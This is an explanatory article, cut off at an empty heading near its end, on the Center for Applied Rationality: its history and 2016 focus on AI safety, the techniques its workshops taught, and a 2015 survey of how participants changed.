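# Rationality training as a way to make AI alignment researchers think better: the Center for Applied Rationality and its results

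## What the Center for Applied Rationality was and why it trained AI safety researchers

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit from Berkeley, California, that teaches techniques for thinking more clearly and acting more effectively. Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded it in 2012, according to the *Mission* page on its website. It has taught mostly through residential workshops, in which a few dozen adults spend about four days with the instructors. CFAR especially hoped to reach people who work, or might one day work, on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, and it has said so openly since December 2016. It paused its workshops in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and now runs them again with a small staff that includes around eight part-time curriculum developers.

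### The problem and the people around it

Alignment is the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue what their makers, or humanity, intend. The worry is greatest for superintelligence, which Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described on the Clearer Thinking podcast as an AI system better than any human at every cognitive task, and probably better than all humans combined. If such a system had the wrong goals, people might be unable to stop it. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked specialists how AI could cause an existential disaster, meaning one that kills or permanently cripples humanity, and the most common story was a takeover by unaligned AI. Some rejected the assumptions behind that story, and others worried more about extreme inequality or a slow collapse of human institutions.

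CFAR grew out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, its mission shifted over the next twelve years from creating friendly AI to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI. Yudkowsky also wrote a long series of essays on how to reason well, which became shared reading on LessWrong, a discussion website. EA Forum's *Rationality community* entry describes the people around that site as interested in cognitive bias, existential risk and Bayesian epistemology, the view that one should use the rules of probability to revise beliefs as evidence comes in. They treated good reasoning as something to practise. LessWrong's *Article summaries* sums up Yudkowsky's 2006 essay on the "martial art" of rationality as "Rationality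 is a technique to be trained."

Two kinds of rationality come up constantly in this literature. Epistemic rationality is skill at forming beliefs that match the world, and instrumental rationality is skill at choosing actions that achieve one's goals. Someone who correctly estimates that a report will take three weeks but starts it the night before the deadline is doing well at the first and badly at the second. In *Three ways CFAR has changed my view of rationality*, Galef (2013) gave the formal counterpart of each. Bayesian inference, the counterpart for beliefs, adjusts the probability of a hypothesis according to how well it predicted the evidence. Expected utility maximisation, the counterpart for actions, picks the action whose possible outcomes are worth most when weighted by probability. She added that a year and a half of developing and testing classes had led CFAR to think less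 in terms of this division.

A course in reasoning habits does not aim to raise general intelligence, the broad mental ability that IQ tests estimate. A highly intelligent person may never ask how long similar projects took other people, and a course could teach that habit.

An effect size expresses a difference in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores spread, so that readers can compare results measured on different scales. For example, IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points. If people who took a course scored 3 points higher than a similar group who didn't, the effect size would be 3/15, or 0.2. That would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

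### From everyone to a selected few

The original ambition was to improve reasoning across a whole population, not only in workshops. In March 2009 Yudkowsky published *Raising the Sanity Waterline*, which uses religion as an example of a wider failure of reasoning. He argued that if every religious idea vanished from every mind tomorrow, the habits of thought that had let those ideas in would remain. He compared religion to a canary that has suffocated in a mine, since removing the bird does not remove the gas. He then asked what one could teach people, without ever mentioning religion, that would raise the "waterline", a population's general standard of reasoning, until people no longer held such beliefs. An answer would have been something for schools, books and mass media.

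CFAR had a narrower focus, and concern about AI was part of it from the beginning. Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* quotes Jennifer Kahn's account in the *New York Times* that Yudkowsky had found people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. According to Kahn, Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered in 2011 to find a way around this. That May and June she and her colleagues held a week-long "mini-camp" with existential risk in its title, and a longer "boot camp" followed over the summer. In July 2011 they incorporated a charity called the Feynman Foundation, which they renamed the Center for Applied Rationality in July 2012. They also held three more mini-camps in the summer of 2012.

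Each CFAR workshop had 25 to 32 participants and could directly help only them. CFAR's home page listed 909 workshop alumni in July 2017, after about five years. By then, reaching large numbers of people was no longer the goal. Salamon (2016), in *Why CFAR's Mission?*, described the aim as improving the thinking of "those who are most likely to actually usefully impact the world". Asked in the comments why CFAR did not go after politicians, she said she was looking for people who scored high on the product of how much good they would do if they thought well and how easily CFAR could help them do so. Students of science and engineering did well on both. She preferred adults to children for the time being because adults could contribute sooner, could often pay their own way, and could tell instructors right away whether a class seemed useful, whereas teenagers tended to be enthusiastic about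 everything.

There were still programmes for the young. Between 2012 and 2020 CFAR ran, or helped to run, several series of events, and their audiences differed a good deal:

| Programme | First held | For whom | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard workshops | 2012, after the 2011 minicamps | Adults who applied, from varied occupations | About four days, residential |
| SPARC (Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition) | August 2012 | Mathematically gifted high-school students | One to two weeks each summer |
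| EuroSPARC, later the European Summer Program on Rationality | 2016 | The same kind of student, in Europe | Eight days in the pilot |
| MIRI Summer Fellows Program | July 2015 | People who might do research on AI safety, for MIRI above all | Almost three weeks |
| AI Risk for Computer Scientists | February 2018 | Computer scientists | Workshops held jointly with MIRI |

The description of the students in the two summer schools comes from Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, a funder's account of a grant, and most of the dates come from Rice and Naik. They count seven standard workshops in 2013, nine in 2014, four in 2015 and eight in 2017. There were eight workshops for computer scientists in 2018 and many more in 2019. MIRI described their content as a mixture of rationality material loosely similar to CFAR's and discussion of AI risk, including forecasts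 and differing ideas of where the technical problems lay. The standard workshops did not include the AI risk discussion. People who speak of CFAR "training alignment researchers" may therefore mean either a general course that some future researchers happened to attend or a recruiting programme that included reasoning exercises, and it matters which one a piece of evidence is about.

Galef stepped down as president at the end of 2016 and Salamon took her place, while Pete Michaud took over from Salamon as executive director. Timothy Telleen-Lawton succeeded Michaud in February 2018. The same month, CFAR announced that it had acquired a permanent venue. That September it disbanded a volunteer council for settling disputes among its alumni, because the council had mishandled allegations of sexual harassment against a member of the community. In 2019 the European summer school became a separate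 organisation. In June 2020, with gatherings impossible, the staff announced a sabbatical to read and consider what to do next.

### The announcement of December 2016

On 3 December 2016 Salamon wrote on LessWrong that CFAR cared especially about AI safety, the field that works on alignment and related dangers, and would direct its efforts accordingly. This was because she thought safety work was "bottlenecked more by our collective epistemology" than by the number of people who endorsed the cause or acted on it. Collective epistemology here means how a group's members arrive at their beliefs, including how each reasons alone and whether they can share evidence, argue productively and correct one another. In her view, building a safe AI was an unsolved research problem, and nobody yet held opinions that would solve it if enough others adopted them. Recruiting more believers would then mostly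 spread the existing opinions.

So CFAR would refrain from "signal boosting", Salamon's term for spreading one's favourite views, and would do "Brier boosting" instead. A Brier score measures the accuracy of predictions. For a yes-or-no event, it is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70 per cent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, so "boosting" here means improving accuracy rather than raising the score. The people Salamon had in mind were students and researchers in AI and machine learning, members of the effective altruism movement (which looks for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort), and enthusiasts willing to work seriously on how thinking works. The general workshops would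 continue, partly because CFAR still depended on the fees. By December 2019 CFAR's website carried the motto *Developing clear thinking for the sake of humanity's future*.

Many of CFAR's own supporters disliked the change. They thought an organisation that teaches people how to reason should be cause-neutral and not favour a conclusion about which of the world's problems matters most. The fullest version of this objection came from a lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended one of the 2011 minicamps, in the comments on Salamon's follow-up post, *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* (2016). He feared that staff who believed AI risk was the most important cause, and who taught and socialised mostly with people who agreed, would be tempted to discover and pass on only the ways of reasoning that led to that belief. They might also miss techniques that a different sort of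 mind would have found. He also argued that a teacher focused on AI risk has almost no way to see failure. Anyone can look up the average global temperature, and someone who has worked against nuclear proliferation for ten years without securing a single warhead knows how the work has gone. Perhaps only technical experts could tell whether ten years of work on AI risk had done any good, but those were the people CFAR proposed to train, and he wondered how many of them would still be able to accuse their teachers of failing.

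He did not object to a series of seminars for AI researchers, but he opposed raising AI's share of CFAR's effort from about half to all, which he thought would increase AI risk on balance. Another commenter answered that the extra focus would do more than add seminars. When everyone in a group knows that the others are committed to the same goal, they can make plans that rely on each other, and a publicly neutral CFAR would undermine that. Others, including some who agreed entirely about the importance of AI, wanted CFAR to stay neutral because an explicit focus would scare off the varied participants it needed.

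In her follow-up post, Salamon wrote that CFAR could stay neutral in some ways but was too small to give every use of rationality equal weight. It could give participants all the information they would want from their own point of view, even where the staff thought some of it misleading. It could introduce them to skilled thinkers on any side and let their values and arguments develop in any direction. It would also avoid doing anything to its students that would work less well if they knew how it worked. Smith and Galef had joined in 2012 intending to build a cause-neutral organisation, and Salamon admitted that her own poor planning, though not deviousness, had led to a different result.

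This is a decent answer to a worry about manipulation, but it does much less for the lawyer's worry, which did not depend on anyone behaving badly. Honest instructors with a room full of like-minded students can still end up with a lopsided set of techniques and no way to notice. Salamon's account years later gives the lawyer some support. She said AI had dropped out of the official curriculum soon after the first minicamps but still influenced whom she wanted to admit. It was also one reason she wanted Bayesian reasoning taught, because she thought people needed it to follow the argument for AI risk. Her account also supports the announcement, because if the aim already influenced CFAR's choices, participants and donors were better off knowing. One donor had held back for years because he suspected a bias, and stopped giving altogether once CFAR confirmed it.

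### The bet, premise by premise

Salamon's arguments of 2016 amount to a bet, and it pays off only if four things are true:

1. Poor thinking, more than a shortage of supporters, holds alignment work back.
2. Teaching can improve the kind of thinking that alignment work needs.
3. A workshop of a few days, with some follow-up, is enough teaching to do it.
4. People who attend go on to work on alignment, in greater numbers or to better effect than they otherwise would have.

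If each of these four premises has a 70 per cent chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is only 24 per cent. That could still justify a few workshops a year if the survival of humanity may depend on it. But it is a reason to ask for evidence on each premise separately, since a good result on one is little evidence for the others.

Salamon used an example about sweeping floors to argue that thinking is the bottleneck. For one floor, she would hire someone who is good at sweeping. For 250, she would hire someone energetic and observant who will get faster along the way. For 10²⁵ floors, sweeping skill doesn't help, and the only hope is someone who can work out a new method, abandoning many wrong guesses before understanding the problem accurately. She thought AI risk was like the 10²⁵ floors. The example shows why existing skills fail on problems of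 a new size, but not that general reasoning skill succeeds on them. Ben Pace, a LessWrong reader, agreed that old methods would fail but asked how rationality skills would lead anyone to the new one. Another critic thought that knowledge of a field matters far more than general thinking skill, so if AI safety lacked philosophy, it should bring in philosophers, as medicine had done for its ethics. To settle this, one would compare past alignment projects that failed through mistakes that better reasoning habits would have caught with projects that failed for lack of knowledge, experiments or staff.

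Teaching can clearly improve some kinds of thinking. Salamon pointed to mathematics students, who acquire a "mathematical maturity" beyond any particular theorem, and to programmers, who find an eighth language much easier to learn than the first. She believed that Yudkowsky's essays, and time spent with him and others, had given her something similar for judging what is true. She was also struck by how often the same advice appeared in unconnected places, including the work of the physicist Richard Feynman, the investor Charlie Munger, Philip Tetlock's forecasting research and ordinary business schools. But successful people who give the same advice may have been good thinkers before they formed any views on good thinking. Mathematicians and programmers also learn from a tight feedback loop, in which they try something, see whether it worked and adjust. Someone with a wrong opinion about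 superintelligence can hold it for a whole career without such a correction.

A commenter, Alyssa Vance, noted that people who teach bridge-building can point to the model bridges their students made and, later, to real ones, and asked what CFAR's equivalent was. Salamon listed practice problems, such as estimating how many minutes one will spend commuting over the next year, or finding the point that a disagreement about oil sales depends on. She wrote that there was "not much to point to as yet" in the way of larger problems solved.

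In the December debate, a commenter argued that teaching rationality improves nobody, citing a story about Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who helped to identify the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Kahneman once led a team writing a textbook on judgement, and its members guessed that they would need about two years. One of them then recalled that about 40 per cent of comparable teams had never finished and that none had finished in under seven years. The team carried on anyway, and the book took eight more years. Someone rightly replied that the commenter's conclusion was too strong, because knowing about an error might make people less prone to it without making them immune. Finding out how much less takes experiments, ideally ones that assign people at random to training or to no training and then test both groups on problems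 unlike the ones practised. Psychologists call improvement on such problems far transfer. Results should include the effect size, because a gain can be real and still too small to matter.

Readers asked Salamon why CFAR taught in workshops of a few days instead of through weekly classes, videos or software. She answered that CFAR had tried one-hour and three-hour classes, single days, and several days with participants commuting, and had held its first immersive workshop only six months into its existence. People who stayed on site were far more likely to give a high rating, from 0 to 10, when asked whether they were glad they had come. They also seemed to the staff to absorb the material more deeply and to speak more honestly as the days passed. One sceptic noted that LessWrong's own members recommended spaced practice, or returning to material at intervals, yet applauded what looked to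 him like a crash course. Salamon replied that the workshop came with follow-up calls and an alumni community, and that she would have chosen another format for teaching facts by rote. Her answer included no measure of reasoning, and participants can be very glad they came to an event that didn't change how they judge evidence. A proper test would examine their reasoning months later and compare it with that of a similar group who had not attended.

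Salamon did not think that finding people who were already capable would be enough to get more people working on alignment. She argued that anyone with enough epistemic rationality, competence and concern for the world would already be working on these problems, and that such people must be scarce because so few people were doing so. A reader, Zoltan Berrigomo, objected that having a large effect on the world also takes luck and a talent for persuading people who do not reason carefully, so able and well-meaning people may be common but unsuccessful. If he was right, CFAR would have done better to look for them.

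This premise is the easiest of the four to collect evidence for, but also the easiest to misread. CFAR could list the alumni who took jobs in AI safety, and Salamon thought it simpler to see whether the MIRI Summer Fellows Program had helped research along than whether a workshop had been good for the world. Yet a programme could produce the same list by choosing people who were already interested and introducing them to each other and to possible employers, without teaching them anything. In 2016, a commenter on *CFAR's new mission statement (on our website)* asked for a comparison that would tell such a programme apart from one whose teaching worked. CFAR had said that it trained "a small number of people" in an unusually good position to help the world, and he asked what showed this, compared with people of the same IQ from the same rich countries. The closest practical substitute would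 be to follow applicants who narrowly missed a place for as many years as those who got one.

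## What the workshops taught

### Four and a half days

CFAR's restarted workshops, which closely follow the format of the old ones, run from Wednesday evening to late Sunday. About 25 participants and five instructors stay in one large house, usually in shared rooms. The median age of participants is 25. CFAR warns applicants to expect more than twelve hours a day of classes and conversation, with breakfast at eight and scheduled activities until nine or half past nine at night. For most classes, the instructors divide people into three groups of about eight and teach the same class several times, reshuffling the groups so that everyone meets everyone else. Between 2012 and 2020, CFAR ran about sixty retreats of four days or more.

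The fee in those years was $3,900, including food and lodging. It now depends on income and ranges from $1,900, for people under 25 or earning less than $75,000 a year, to $4,900. Dissatisfied participants can ask for a refund. In an early announcement, *New applied rationality workshops (April, May, and July)*, CFAR also offered an optional extra day for planning how to use the material at home, and six weeks of one-to-one follow-up. Participants now get four coaching calls.

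On the first evening everyone writes a "bugs list" of problems they want to solve and things they want to start doing. Later classes use these lists so that people practise on their own problems. In CFAR's sample schedule, most of the next two days goes to techniques. In an optional evening exercise, people try something they have been avoiding, such as singing in public, and compare what happens with what they expected. By the last day participants spend most of their time applying the techniques to problems they choose.

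When CFAR announced the new workshops, Salamon added two points to her earlier case for holding them on site over several days. She said that people need about two days to get used to a group of strangers, and that she thinks they reason differently among people who welcome it. If she is right, the group may help participants as much as the classes do, and those whose thinking improves will find it hard to tell which helped.

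### Where the techniques came from

Participants also receive a handbook, which Duncan Sabien wrote in 2016 while on CFAR's staff. It was meant to remind people of classes they had attended. Sabien (2021), in *Participant Handbook*, compares studying it alone to reading about how to swing a tennis racket, which probably does little to improve anyone's tennis. LessWrong republished the handbook in 2022 as Sabien's *CFAR Handbook*, describing it as a historical artifact.

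Many chapters open with a rating of CFAR's confidence in the material. The lowest of the five grades, "preliminary/tentative", covers new theories and untested conjectures. "Mixed" material combines established research with speculation. "Anecdotally strong" material has little or no formal research behind it but has improved through feedback from participants. "Firm" material applies well-known concepts from fields such as psychology and economics. The top grade, "established and confirmed", is for methods that reliably have large effects.

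The six techniques below differ in what they are for and where they came from.

| Technique | The failure it was meant to fix | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger-action plans | Good intentions that never become actions | Published psychology |
| Goal factoring | Choosing between two options when a third would be better | CFAR's own |
| Murphyjitsu | Plans that ignore foreseeable obstacles | Adapted from the pre-mortem, a business exercise |
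| Double crux | Arguments in which each side repeats its conclusion | CFAR's own |
| Focusing | Dismissing or explaining away a vague unease | Adapted from psychotherapy |
| Internal double crux | Accepting an argument without feeling that it is true | CFAR's own |

CFAR kept changing its techniques after it began teaching them. According to CFAR's *Applied Rationality Workshops*, instructors watch how people respond, check back weeks or months later, and revise a technique based on what seems useful. This process can weed out confusing instructions and exercises that nobody uses, but, like participants' ratings, it is a poor test of whether a technique improves anyone's decisions.

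### Trigger-action plans and goal factoring

A trigger-action plan links a specific event to a specific action. Psychologists call such plans implementation intentions, and their usual form is "if situation S occurs, then I will do R". *Setting One's Mind on Action* (Gollwitzer, 2015) lists four difficulties they help with: getting started, staying on track, not overextending oneself, and giving up a method that isn't working.

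CFAR taught the technique in four steps. Participants chose a goal, found a trigger that would happen anyway, chose an action, and rehearsed the link between them in their imagination, ideally ten times. Someone who wants more exercise might decide to look at the stairs on feeling the metal handle of the office door. The handle is a better trigger than "when I go inside" because it is harder to miss. Looking at the stairs works better than climbing them as the action, since it takes no willpower and still reminds the person of the goal. Instructors used to suggest taking the stairs, until follow-up conversations showed that some people still took the lift and just felt guilty about it.

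Of the six techniques, this one has by far the most evidence behind it, and CFAR gave it the top grade. Sabien cites a 2006 meta-analysis in which Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 studies with 8,461 participants. The average effect size was 0.65, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 74th. It was 0.59 in the 34 studies about changing behaviour for a personal or health goal. If-then plans work less well for people who aren't very committed to the goal. One remedy is to imagine achieving the goal and then the obstacles in the way. In a 2010 experiment, combining this exercise with an if-then plan cut unhealthy snacking more than either did alone.

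The true benefit may well be smaller than 0.65. Gollwitzer was assessing his own idea, and averages of published studies often come out too high because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. If the true effect were half as large, a plan would still move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd, which is a lot for a minute's work. *If-then planning*, by Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer, reviews later work on other questions, including how such plans affect people's flexibility and their behaviour in situations they hadn't planned for. These effects matter for research, where much of what happens is unplanned. The handbook also cites no trial of CFAR's own additions, such as choosing an action as small as a glance. An if-then plan helps people do what they have already decided to do, so it can get a researcher to the desk every morning without improving the work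 done there.

Goal factoring is for the earlier stage of deciding what to do. Sabien introduces it with a parable about two shoppers who want the last orange on a stall. Cutting it in half would disappoint both, but when the farmer asks what they want it for, one turns out to need only the peel and the other only the flesh. The method has five steps:

1. Pick an action that is costly, or that you do without being sure why.
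2. Prepare yourself to accept any answer, including carrying on as before.
3. List every goal the action serves, including less flattering ones such as looking competent.
4. Think of other ways to reach each goal, and combine them.
5. Imagine following the new plan and check for anything it leaves out.

To check the list in step 3, you imagine a button that would achieve every goal on it without you taking the action. If you would hesitate to press the button, the list is missing a goal.

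*Goal Factoring*, the LessWrong version of the chapter, uses Valentine Smith as its main example. Smith was teaching students and resented the hours he spent marking. He listed what marking achieved, including giving students feedback, motivating them, and showing that he cared. After considering silly ideas such as random grades, he had students answer each test question in black pen, then correct their own work in red while he projected the solution. The new system needed a few rounds of adjustment, but it met all his goals and took him much less time. CFAR rated the technique "anecdotally strong" and said that it came from no particular body of psychological research. Smith's story illustrates the technique well but is weak evidence that it works, because he helped invent the method and a handbook is less likely to include stories of people who tried it without success.

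### Murphyjitsu and double crux

Murphyjitsu takes its name from Murphy's law, that anything that can go wrong will. It belongs with what CFAR called the "inner simulator", a person's intuitive sense of what usually happens. Most people can't list the forces acting on a laptop that someone has balanced on the edge of a table, but they can easily picture what will happen to it. Murphyjitsu applies the same intuition to one's own plans:

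1. Write out the plan in steps concrete enough to picture, with dates.
2. Imagine learning months from now that it failed, and notice how surprised you are.
3. If you aren't shocked, tell the most plausible story of how it failed.
4. Add one action that would prevent that failure.
5. Imagine failure again, and repeat until it would shock you.

Just asking what could go wrong doesn't work very well. *Murphyjitsu*, another of the republished chapters, describes an experiment in which 37 psychology students estimated when they would finish their theses if everything went as badly as possible. On average they predicted 48.6 days and took 55.5, about a week longer than their worst case. It may be easier to start by imagining that the plan has already failed. In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people who imagined an outcome as already real thought of more plausible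 ways for it to come about than people who considered it as a possibility. The psychologist Gary Klein used this idea to create the pre-mortem, which Farnam Street describes as a meeting that a group holds before a big decision. CFAR adapted it for one person to do alone, and added the surprise test and the repetition.

Although CFAR rated this material "firm", the chapter acknowledges that nobody has formally studied the whole technique. The 1989 study measured how many explanations people could think of. A longer list of possible failures helps only if it includes the one that would have happened and the planner acts on it.

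Double crux is a technique for two people who disagree. According to Sabien, arguments go nowhere when they stay on the level of conclusions. If one person says that a country should spend more on space exploration and the other calls it a waste, neither has given the other anything to examine. A crux is a belief that would change your mind about the conclusion if it turned out to be false. A double crux is a statement that the two people disagree about and that could change either one's mind about the original question, ideally one they can check. They first make the disagreement specific, preferably as a choice between actions. Each then lists their own cruxes, and they look for one they share. They imagine it settled each way and ask whether they would change their minds. If not, they look for another.

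CFAR placed double crux in its lowest grade, and the handbook says that it has yet to receive formal study. Part of the rationale comes from Aumann's agreement theorem, which holds that ideal Bayesian reasoners should, under certain assumptions, end up with the same opinion. Real people don't meet those assumptions, and they also become defensive when a disagreement seems to threaten their image of themselves as capable and good. The handbook cites research showing that this defensiveness interferes with reasoning, but that research doesn't show that looking for a double crux overcomes it.

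### An example: the stalled project

Suppose a researcher, Ruth, has spent nine months on a tool that uses a language model's internal signals to flag its false answers. It works on the model she built it for but does little better than guessing on a second one. Her colleague Daniel thinks she should drop it and join his project, but Ruth wants three more months.

She starts with Murphyjitsu. Her plan is to have better training examples by the middle of April, a rebuilt tool by 1 May and a paper by the end of June. She imagines that it is July and the tool still doesn't work on the second model, and she isn't surprised. She pictures herself changing a setting every week, getting a slightly better score and putting off the decision about whether to stop. So she adds a rule that she will stop if the tool catches fewer than 75 per cent of the second model's false answers on 1 May. She imagines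 July again, and failure still seems likely, because she can picture scoring 71 on 1 May and giving herself another month. This time she adds a trigger-action plan: when the test finishes, she will forward the result to Daniel before she looks for excuses. When she imagines July a third time, she would be surprised to find herself still working on a tool that had failed the test, though not surprised that it had failed. The changes don't make the tool more likely to work, but she will find out by May whether it does and act on the answer.

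Psychology offers some support for Ruth's rule. Gollwitzer's list includes giving up a faulty method, and *Mindset Theory of Action Phases and If-Then Planning* (Keller, Bieleke and Gollwitzer, 2019) discusses a study on using if-then plans to curb escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more and more into a failing course of action. But no research on planning can establish whether 75 per cent is the right threshold for her.

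Ruth and Daniel then try double crux. "Is the project promising?" is too vague to settle, so they ask whether Ruth should spend the next six weeks on the tool or on Daniel's project. Ruth thinks the second model contains the signal she needs and that careless examples have hidden it. She also wants a paper. Daniel doubts that the signal exists, and his project is short of people. The paper can't be a double crux, because Daniel would think working on the tool was a mistake even if a journal accepted the paper. They can use the signal's existence as a double crux, so they turn it into a prediction that, with 500 carefully checked examples, the tool will catch at least 75 per cent of the second model's false answers. Ruth gives this a 65 per cent chance and Daniel 15 per cent.

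Suppose they agree that carrying on has a 90 per cent chance of being the better choice if the prediction holds, and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't. Ruth gives the prediction a 65 per cent chance of holding, so her confidence in carrying on is 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.62. Daniel gives it 15 per cent, so his is 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.22. They differ by 40 percentage points only because they disagree about the prediction. Checking the examples and running the test will take three days, after which both of them will be at 90 per cent or both at 10.

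Before starting, Ruth imagines a score of 55 and notices that she would still want to carry on because she has promised the tool to a funder, a reason neither of them had mentioned. She writes to the funder, who would be happy with a report on why the tool failed. When she imagines a score of 55 again, she is willing to stop.

In real disagreements, people often have several reasons that matter a little and none that matters a lot, and the numbers are seldom so tidy. Even when double crux goes as smoothly as it did for Ruth and Daniel, it won't lead two people to question what they both believe, because it looks for a point on which they differ. If both wrongly assume that flagging false answers would make a powerful AI safer, they could run the test, agree about the result and still waste the next year.

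### Problems with no agreed method

Ruth at least has a score to look at, which much alignment research lacks. Sabien treats the skill of producing hypotheses as tacit knowledge, which people have but can't fully put into words, like knowing how to ride a bicycle. He doesn't claim that CFAR could teach people to have great ideas. CFAR tried to help people move between their tacit sense of a problem and explicit reasoning about it.

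Focusing, the technique CFAR used most directly for this, comes from the psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin. In Sabien's account, Gendlin asked why some patients improved and others didn't, and concluded that how they talked mattered more than which therapy they had or how skilled the therapist was. The patients who did well would pause, try a description, notice that it wasn't quite right and try another, while those who did badly had a ready explanation for everything.

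To use Focusing, you choose something that bothers you, sit comfortably and look for what Gendlin called the felt sense, often a physical feeling such as tightness in the chest. You then try out a word or phrase as a "handle" for it and wait, perhaps for half a minute, to see whether it fits. Someone who begins with "we've been fighting a lot" might try several phrases before arriving at "I'm the only one trying to fix things" and feeling a sort of click. Sabien cautions that the phrase may describe the feeling accurately and still be false. He advises beginners not to start with anything frightening or traumatic.

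A researcher could use the same steps when a proposed definition of a safe AI system seems wrong to her but she can't say why. She might try "it's too broad", find that it doesn't fit, and eventually reach "it assumes that the system won't change while we are studying it". She could then look for a case in which the system changes and the definition fails. Salamon (2022), in *Comment reply*, recalled that the programmes meant to help MIRI's research were sometimes fruitful, and that "Gendlin's 'Focusing' for research" gained standing because it had played a part in concrete progress. This is more relevant to alignment than Gendlin's observations of his patients, but it is one founder's recollection, and it doesn't show how the same researchers would have done if they had spent the time thinking in their usual way.

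According to the chapter on Murphyjitsu, the inner simulator often gives a confident answer even about things outside a person's experience. Drivers who skid on ice for the first time tend to slam on the brakes, because braking has always stopped the car before. Ruth has plenty of experience of her own habits, so her sense that she would keep tinkering deserves some trust. A hunch about how a superintelligence would behave is based on much less experience, and Focusing can make such a hunch clearer without making it more reliable.

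Internal double crux applies double crux to a conflict within one person. Salamon developed it partly from how mathematicians read textbooks. A reader may check a proof, find it sound, and still not see why the theorem has to be true. She then goes back and forth between the proof and her intuition until the theorem is obvious. In the version for AI risk, which took about ninety minutes, participants held a conversation with themselves about whether the danger was real, and even whether words such as "AI" referred to anything definite. One side gave the abstract arguments, and the other described what the person actually expected to happen. The aim was a view that both sides could accept, and that would be more accurate because it drew on both kinds of knowledge.

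Salamon gave internal double crux a prominent place in the MIRI Summer Fellows Program and the workshops for computer scientists. The evidence for the exercise came from instructors' observations and participants' reports. Instructors saw, among other things, that it often persuaded people to take AI risk seriously. Salamon later suspected that it often helped people talk themselves into things they already wanted to believe. The sample schedule for the new general workshops includes a class on finding cruxes but none on internal double crux.

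## Surveys of workshop participants

People who went to CFAR's workshops mostly liked them. By the end of 2013, after about a dozen workshops, the average answer to "Are you glad you came?" was 9.3 out of 10. Finding out whether participants were any different a year later is harder. CFAR tried twice, with a small randomised trial in 2012 and a larger survey of people who attended in 2014 and 2015, but wrote up only the survey in detail.

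### The 2015 longitudinal study

In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, CFAR research associate Dan Keys (2015) compared participants' answers about a week before a workshop with their answers about a year later. The participants came from nine workshops held between February 2014 and April 2015. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 (69 per cent) took the second. Their average age was 26.8, and the two surveys were 190 to 564 days apart, with an average of 361.

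The questions covered well-being, personality, behaviour and productivity. Some came from existing psychological scales, such as a 44-item personality inventory, and CFAR wrote many of the others. CFAR also hoped to help people form more accurate beliefs and do more good in the world, but the study did not focus on either.

Thirteen of the 24 measures showed statistically significant improvement. The effect sizes below are in standard deviations of the pre-workshop scores. Keys gave no confidence intervals, but his effect sizes and test statistics are enough to approximate them. A wide interval means the data fit both a small change and a large one.

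| Measure | Established scale or question? | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using effective approaches to projects | No | 0.45 | 0.31 to 0.59 |
| Finding that emotions help more than they hinder | No | 0.41 | 0.21 to 0.61 |
| Satisfaction with work, school or career | No | 0.36 | 0.18 to 0.54 |
| How often people find a useful new technique | No | 0.34 | 0.19 to 0.49 |
| Feeling less "stuck" in life | No | 0.31 | 0.11 to 0.51 |
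| Conscientiousness | Yes | 0.24 | 0.13 to 0.35 |
| Feeling motivated during working hours | No | 0.24 | 0.03 to 0.45 |
| Happiness | Yes | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.31 |
| Satisfaction with life as a whole | Yes | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.33 |
| General self-efficacy (confidence in solving problems) | Yes | 0.16 | 0.00 to 0.32 |
| Satisfaction with romantic life | No | 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.29 |
| Emotional stability | Yes | 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.22 |
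| Extraversion | Yes | 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.20 |

Before the workshop, participants reported finding a technique that worked for them about once every 98 days, and a year later about once every 59 days. They heard about new techniques no more often than before, but they tried more of them, and 39 per cent of those they tried worked, up from 31 per cent. The rise in romantic satisfaction came mainly from people finding partners. The share in a relationship rose from 58 to 67 per cent, while those with partners were no more satisfied with their relationships than before.

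The other eleven measures did not change significantly. Income barely changed (0.05), and people worked slightly fewer hours (−0.10). They rated their efficiency at work at 69 per cent of their best, up from 65, a rise just short of significance. There was no clear change in satisfaction with friendships, social support, openness to experience, agreeableness, perfectionism, or the belief that one can change and improve. People did not have more conversations about their own biases, faults and strategies.

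If nothing had changed, about one of the 24 measures would have come out significant by chance. Thirteen were significant, which is too many for chance to explain. Either the participants had changed or they had started to answer the questions differently.

The eleventh measure was a reasoning puzzle. Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The puzzle doesn't state whether Anne is married, but the answer is yes either way. If she is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. To keep people from benefiting from practice, CFAR gave the puzzle to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards, about 60 people each time. Before the workshop 34 per cent got it right, and afterwards 43 per cent did. With groups that small, a true effect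 size of 0.2 would produce a significant result only about one time in five. The interval for the effect size runs from −0.18 to 0.56.

The survey also tested for three well-known biases, including poor calibration, which means being more or less confident than one's record justifies. The participants as a group showed no significant bias on any of the three, so the tests couldn't have detected an improvement. This is the part of the study most relevant to the claim that CFAR could help people think better about AI, and its results are consistent with either no effect or a fairly large one.

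### Other explanations for the gains

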